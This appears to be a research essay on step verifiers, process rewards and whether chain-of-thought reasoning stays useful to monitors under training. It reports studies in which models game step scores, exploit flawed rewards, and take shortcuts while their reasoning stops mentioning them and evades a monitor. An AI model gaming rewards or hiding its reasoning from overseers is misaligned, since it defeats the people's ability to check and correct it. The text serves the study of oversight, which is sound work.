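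A verifier trained on outcome labels can still learn to check the steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a verifier that writes out its own checks before judging the answer, and argues that rewarding only correct final verdicts can also improve its judgement of individual steps. This depends on the verifier needing the steps to reach its verdict, because the reward gives it less incentive to check them if it can work out the answer itself.

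### The same reasoning with a different answer key

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested what happens when a verifier learns the answer. They collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists and AI models identified the first false step in each, and the lead author settled disagreements. Eight models then looked for errors. Only one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written solutions.

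Without the answer key, the eight models had an average balanced accuracy of 0.637, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed. The best model, Claude Fable 5, flagged 72.6% of faulty solutions and passed 96.1% of sound ones. With this mix of solutions, about 81% of the solutions it passed would be sound. On average, the models named the exact first wrong step in only 26% of faulty solutions, though human annotators in a pilot study also agreed on the exact step less than half the time.

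Telling the models the correct answer raised their balanced accuracy to 0.796. Nearly all of the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where comparing the last line with the key is enough to detect an error. In solutions with right answers but faulty reasoning, the models found slightly fewer errors than before, a difference that could be due to chance. Flagging every solution whose answer didn't match the key, without using the reasoning, would have scored 0.888, better than the models' average.

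Yeadon and colleagues then left 82 faulty solutions unchanged but gave seven of the models a false answer key that matched each solution's wrong answer. The share of solutions the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key and 39 points lower than with no key. In 177 cases, a model had found the exact first error before seeing any key. It passed the solution in 98 of those cases when given the false key and in 2 when given the true key. Stronger models were also affected, including Fable 5, which flagged 83% of these solutions without a key and 19% with the false one.

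The reverse test paired sound solutions with a wrong answer key, and flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of the new flags, the models marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong instead of identifying the mismatch between the final answer and the key.

An error that a model has already located is still an error when the final answer is correct, although, as Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge, it is reasonable to expect fewer mistakes in a solution whose answer is known to be right. These results show how strongly a model's belief about the answer can override its judgement of the steps. A verifier without an answer key can form such a belief by solving the problem itself, so the same effect may occur in ordinary use, although this experiment didn't test that.

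Verifiers also miss errors for simpler reasons. *C2-Faith* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini accepted altered steps more often when they contained words such as "let" and "substitute", and less often when they contained equations. *LogicGraph* (2026) gives an example of a proof step that omits a necessary rule. An exact checker rejects the step, but several language models accept it, perhaps because they supply the missing rule themselves.

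### How often right answers have faulty reasoning

Selecting or rewarding solutions by their answers alone lets bad reasoning through whenever it ends in a right answer. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used a language model to check correct solutions from three open models and found faulty reasoning in 20–40% of them. The faults included guessed answers and missing steps that were necessary.

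The rate was lower for the newer models that Yeadon and colleagues studied. Of 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. In most of these, the error didn't affect the answer because the model had corrected it, abandoned that line of thought, made a false side remark or miscalculated by too little to change the result. The main argument failed in only two. In one of those, part of the task was to say whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute adds mass to the bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity.

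A step verifier that rejects all 24 is therefore stricter than one that asks whether the answer has adequate support.

### What selection makes the answer depend on

Let V be the verifier's score. A best-of-N system releases the answer Aᵢ from the solution with the highest value of

V(Q, Rᵢ, Aᵢ)

where Rᵢ is that solution's reasoning. If V responds to errors in the reasoning, the released answer depends on what the reasoning says. This is a different kind of dependence from that of a separate answerer.

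The ticket problem might have two candidate solutions, one that calculates a cost of 42 and answers 8, and one that calculates 38 and answers 12. With the step scores above, they get 0.90 and 0.09, so the system releases 8. If someone changes 42 to 40 in the first solution but leaves its answer at 8, a good verifier might lower its score to 0.05, and the system would then release 12. An answerer that had to follow the edited reasoning would have said 10, which neither candidate gives.

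When every candidate solution gives the answer 8, the verifier can only choose which explanation accompanies it or reject them all. Since V includes the question, the verifier may also have computed the answer itself and favoured any solution that reached it, which would be another way of bypassing the reasoning.

In any candidate, the generator may also have reached the answer without using the reasoning it wrote. Neither a human reader nor a verifier that reads only the text can rule this out, though the verifier's approval may still be a sound reason to accept the answer.

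### Can training on step scores change how answers arise?

Defenders of step verifiers can reply that verifiers are useful for training as well as selection. A generator rewarded for sound steps may learn to reach its answers through them instead of guessing an answer and then filling in the steps.

Ding and colleagues provide some support for this. When they trained a Qwen maths model with rewards for right answers only, its accuracy rose, but about 30% of its right answers still had faulty reasoning throughout training. Their alternative reward is 1 for a right answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a right answer with faulty reasoning and −1 for a wrong answer. A 4-billion-parameter verifier, trained to locate errors, decides which right answers have faulty reasoning.

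As in Markovian training, the algorithm compares each reward with the batch's average, so the effect of a reward of 0 changes over time. If a batch of ten has two sound solutions, two faulty ones with right answers and six wrong answers, the average reward is −0.4. The faulty solutions, with a reward of 0, are above average, so the generator learns to write more like them. Once six solutions are sound, two are faulty and two have wrong answers, the average is 0.4 and training discourages the faulty ones. With this method, the share of correct solutions with faulty reasoning fell, and accuracy on competition maths and science questions improved.

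We would expect better steps if the generator had started to rely on them, but a generator that can produce the answer without them can also learn to write a better justification. Editing the steps would help distinguish these explanations.

Training on step scores can also teach a generator to raise its scores without improving its reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model on competition problems using step scores alone. The scores rose above 0.9 while fewer than 4% of its answers were right. The problems were probably too hard for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which would explain the low accuracy but not the high scores. With one verifier, the model learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning, and with another it wrote very little, which left few errors to find. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) reports a similar shift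 toward short, cautious answers.

Other attempts have had mixed results. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) finds that a very small model trained only on step rewards often contradicted itself over long chains of reasoning, while models trained on both steps and answers made fewer serious errors. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that many ways of rewarding steps in logic and algebra problems all failed to give a useful training signal.

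A designer could instead reward dependence on the reasoning, for example by testing whether the answer changes when someone shortens the reasoning or inserts an error. *CRoS* (2026) finds that earlier rewards of this kind have side effects. Rewards based on shortening led models to write less informative reasoning and derive their answers less explicitly. Rewards based on inserted errors led models to explore less and correct themselves less often. The second result fits a known weakness of error-insertion tests, in which a model that corrects the inserted error can score as if it had ignored the reasoning.

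## Does training on the answer alter a separate reasoner?

Developers can change a model's reasoning without scoring that reasoning. Much of a model's training rewards only the final output, for being right, polite or well presented. If that training also changes how the model reasons, separating the reasoner from the answerer may be less useful at the end of training than at the start.

### How pressure on the answer reaches the reasoning

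Training a model on its answers can also change its reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* calls this effect feedback spillover, a term it takes from Marks and colleagues. One cause is shared weights. When a single network writes both the reasoning and the answer, training it to avoid a topic in its answers can make it avoid the topic in its reasoning too. Korbak and colleagues give the example of training outputs to score well with a preference model, which predicts what people will like.

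Spillover can also happen between two separate networks. The reasoning influences the answer, so some reasoning leads to rewarded answers more often, and training reinforces it. Let r(A) be a reward that depends only on the answer, θ the reasoner's parameters and φ the answerer's. The policy gradient moves them in these directions, averaged over many attempts:

reasoner: r(A) × ∇ log p(R | Q), with respect to θ

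answerer: r(A) × ∇ log p(A | Q, R), with respect to φ

The reasoner's update contains r(A), even though no part of the reward depends on the words in R.

Suppose the ticket problem comes with a note that gives the answer as 8. The system earns 1 for a right answer and loses 1 if its reply mentions the note. Half the time the reasoner writes "the note says 8", and the answerer then mentions the note in 60% of its replies. The other half of the time the reasoner writes out the sums, and the answerer mentions the note in 10%. If every answer is right, the average reward is 0.4 when the reasoner cites the note and 0.9 when it writes out the sums, which are 0.25 below and 0.25 above the overall average of 0.65. Training therefore teaches the reasoner to stop citing the note, even if it still gets the 8 from there.

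This pressure disappears once the answerer learns never to mention the note, because both kinds of reasoning then get a reward of 1. But the reasoner may have changed by then, and the reward doesn't train it to change back.

Korbak and colleagues describe a slower form of spillover. If the people who rate a model's outputs can also see its reasoning, their ratings may partly reflect what they thought of the reasoning. A reward model trained on those ratings could pass on the raters' preferences about reasoning, even if it later sees only outputs.

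### One model to reason and another to present

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed dividing the work between two models, an idea first known as Shoggoth/Face and later as Mind/Face. The Mind reasons at length and reaches a conclusion. The Face reads the reasoning and conclusion and writes the reply the user sees. Developers train only the Face to make replies pleasant, so this training does not reward the Mind for making its reasoning look good.

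The Face is a separate network, so it can't get hidden information from the Mind's cached states, which an attention mask still allows. However, if the Face also receives the question, it can answer without using the reasoning. The proposal protects the wording of the reasoning but doesn't by itself make the answer depend on it.

Drori, Marks and colleagues tested a version of the idea in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025). They trained models to succeed at tasks while penalising certain content in the output. When one model wrote both the reasoning and the output, the penalty could also change the reasoning. In the *Roadmap*'s example, a penalty for mentioning cheating in the output also suppresses discussion of it in the reasoning, but the model goes on cheating.

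Separate models don't share weights, but the reward can still reinforce some kinds of reasoning over others. Drori and colleagues therefore also tried excluding the output penalty from the reasoning's training signal. In the example with the note, the reasoner would then get a reward of 1 for a right answer whether or not it cited the note, so training would favour neither kind of reasoning. Their remedies gave a better combination of task performance and readable reasoning than ordinary training.

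Running two models takes more memory and computation, because both have to stay loaded and the Face has to process the reasoning again. If the Face is the same size as the Mind, the computation should at most double. In one multi-turn task where a judging model penalised outputs, training took about 30% longer for the same number of attempts, before any work to make it more efficient. A smaller Face would need less memory and computation.

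Splitting the reward also requires someone to decide which part belongs to the task and which to presentation. Politeness is easy to assign to presentation, but the decision is much harder when the task reward itself is flawed, for example when a program can earn it by passing an incomplete set of tests. The reasoner then learns from the flawed reward, whichever model writes the reply.

### Freezing the reasoner

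Developers can rule out spillover by freezing the reasoner. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, did this to avoid the loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues had found when they trained a model to write solutions that were easy to check. Kim and Lee trained a solver to get right answers, froze it, and then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it. The translator also practised a sneaky role, in which it received the right answer and had to argue convincingly for a wrong one.

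| System | Accuracy on 1,024 grade-school maths problems |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time, so the readable version was almost as accurate as the original. The single model's lower score is harder to interpret, because that model could not reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be another main cause of the low score.

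Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the solver's answer, even if it gets there by a completely different argument. The translator starts from a finished solution, so its text is post hoc, and anyone who wants to know what the answer was based on has to read the solver's own work. Kim and Lee also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

The translator's reward may even favour persuasive arguments for wrong answers. The translator writes four versions of each solution, and the training program compares how well they convince the verifier. When the solver is wrong, a version that scores above the four's average loses points in proportion to the gap, which seems meant to discourage persuasion. But a version at or below the average loses a flat 2 points, and with four versions the proportional penalty is always less than 2. The translator therefore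 loses least by being slightly more convincing than average.

### Google's accidental penalty

Both designs rely on developers not training the reasoner on certain rewards, but companies have done so by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a reward in a way the designers didn't intend) accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well.

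*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes details of a small training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run didn't contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

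If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, 100 shortcuts at the start became about 126 by the end. The number that it didn't mention then rose from about 11 to

126 × 0.364 ≈ 46

The number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, from about 89 to 80, while hacking-related words fell by 61%. The model therefore seems mostly to have said less about each shortcut, though it also left many more of them unmentioned. At the end of training, it still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts.

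Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and discussion of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout that run. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the change, though it comes from only two small runs.

Similar accidents elsewhere had less visible effects. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed in May 2026 that the company had mistakenly graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well a monitor could use their reasoning, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning texts to the reward function through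 an error that also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

### When rewards on reasoning and answers conflict

*Aligned, orthogonal or in-conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to predict when rewarding the reasoning will make it less informative. It treats a reward on the reasoning as pressure on its words, and a reward on the output as pressure on the computation that produces the output. The prediction depends on whether words that earn the first reward can still describe a computation that earns the second.

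- **Aligned:** The rewarded words help the model do the task well. A reward for sound steps in a maths solution is an example.
- **Orthogonal:** The reward on the words doesn't affect what they can describe. A model that has to reason in capital letters can still announce, in capitals, that it is about to cheat.
- **In conflict:** The model can't earn both rewards while describing what it does. A penalty for mentioning cheating has this effect when cheating is how the model earns its reward for the task.

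They trained models with rewards of all three kinds. In one task, a model had to track a series of coin flips, and a length penalty led it to use abbreviations that no longer showed clearly which state it was tracking. In another, it had to hide a flaw in a program. In both tasks, conflicting rewards made the reasoning much less useful to a monitor, while aligned and orthogonal rewards didn't. Models also had more difficulty learning from conflicting rewards, which suggests that they have a strong initial tendency to write down what they are doing.

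Google's run fits the framework's description of a conflict, since the model was evidently still rewarded for taking shortcuts but not for mentioning them. The framework could also explain why OpenAI saw so little harm, if OpenAI's graders seldom penalised words the model needed to describe its work. Weaker or less frequent pressure during training would explain the lack of harm just as well.

A penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one in Markovian training, can create the same conflict even when no grader reads the reasoning, because the original model may rarely have written about cheating.

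### Reasoning that steers the answer without explaining it

Kaufmann and colleagues assume that the reasoning is transparent before training and that the model does important work in it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied what happens when models learn a behaviour that needs little or no written work. They trained three open models with rewards on the output alone. Each flawed reward paid for something other than what the prompt asked for:

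| Task | Prompt asks for | Flawed reward pays for | Outputs that exploited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following an instruction | No more than a set number of words | More than that number | 100% |
| Scoring two responses that people liked equally | A fair comparison | Favouring the one by Gemini | 93–100% |
| Programming | Code that passes every test | Code that passes some tests and fails others | 59–67% |

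A monitor built on GPT-5.6 Luna that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the flaw. On the first task, models wrote up to three times the word limit while their reasoning was mostly about how to stay within it. On the programming task, the reasoning in some runs shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

The reasoning could become less useful to the monitor even without a direct contradiction between prompt and reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, this happened for two of the three models. The reasoning became more useful for the third, gpt-oss-120b, because it listed the many topics the model planned to cover, and a long list is a sign of a long answer.

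They then gave the trained models' reasoning to the original models, which had never learned to exploit the rewards, and had them write the outputs. This is in effect a two-stage system with a trained reasoner and an untrained answerer, although the answerer also saw the prompt. On the word-limit task, the reasoning's long lists of topics led the original models to write overlong answers about as often as reasoning that openly stated the flawed goal did. On the scoring task, the reasoning often ended with the biased scores, and the original models copied them.

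In both tasks, the answer depended on the reasoning, but a reader couldn't tell from the reasoning why the answer came out as it did. A reader can partly see the dependence, because a list of topics is written in ordinary words and affects the answer in an ordinary way. But the reader can't see that the reasoner listed so many topics because long answers had earned rewards. Separating the models doesn't prevent this, because the influence of those rewards passes through the text that the answerer is supposed to use.

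Viteri and colleagues used cross-model transfer as evidence against private codes, but it wouldn't detect this problem either, because a list of topics works on any model that reads English. The *Roadmap* says it is unclear whether pressure on outputs alone would lead a reasoner to develop private codes.

### Training the reasoning to be more informative

Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to tell the model what it is being rewarded for. They show a language model outputs and scores from a first training run and have it propose eight descriptions of the reward. They keep the description that most improves the original model's score when added to the prompt. One description was that the reward favours the response written by Gemini, whatever its quality.

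The researchers then train the original model again, with the description in half of the prompts. The training program leaves the description out when it updates the model, so the model learns to state the goal by itself. They don't need to know in advance what is wrong with the reward.

The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%. In the programming task, models began to write sentences such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The monitor also raised more false alarms, particularly about models trained to score responses fairly. Their reasoning now included statements that the scores should be as close as possible to a tie regardless of quality, which looked suspicious.

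When the original models wrote programs from this more explicit reasoning, they exploited the flawed reward 28 percentage points more often than with the earlier reasoning. On the word-limit task, the rate hardly changed; the training made the reasoning more readable but didn't give it more influence over the answer.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes a more general training target that doesn't require a description of the reward. It rewards a model for increasing

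I(R; A | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, R)

This is how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the question. Completeness is how much the question reduces that uncertainty for someone who already knows the reasoning. This target encourages the reasoner to put more information in the text, unlike Jia and colleagues' update-time masks.

The measure doesn't distinguish explaining an answer from merely stating it. In the example with the note, suppose the reasoner answers 8 when it trusts the note and something else when it doesn't. Writing only "the answer is 8" would remove all uncertainty about the output and earn the highest possible score, but a reader wouldn't learn that the 8 came from the note.
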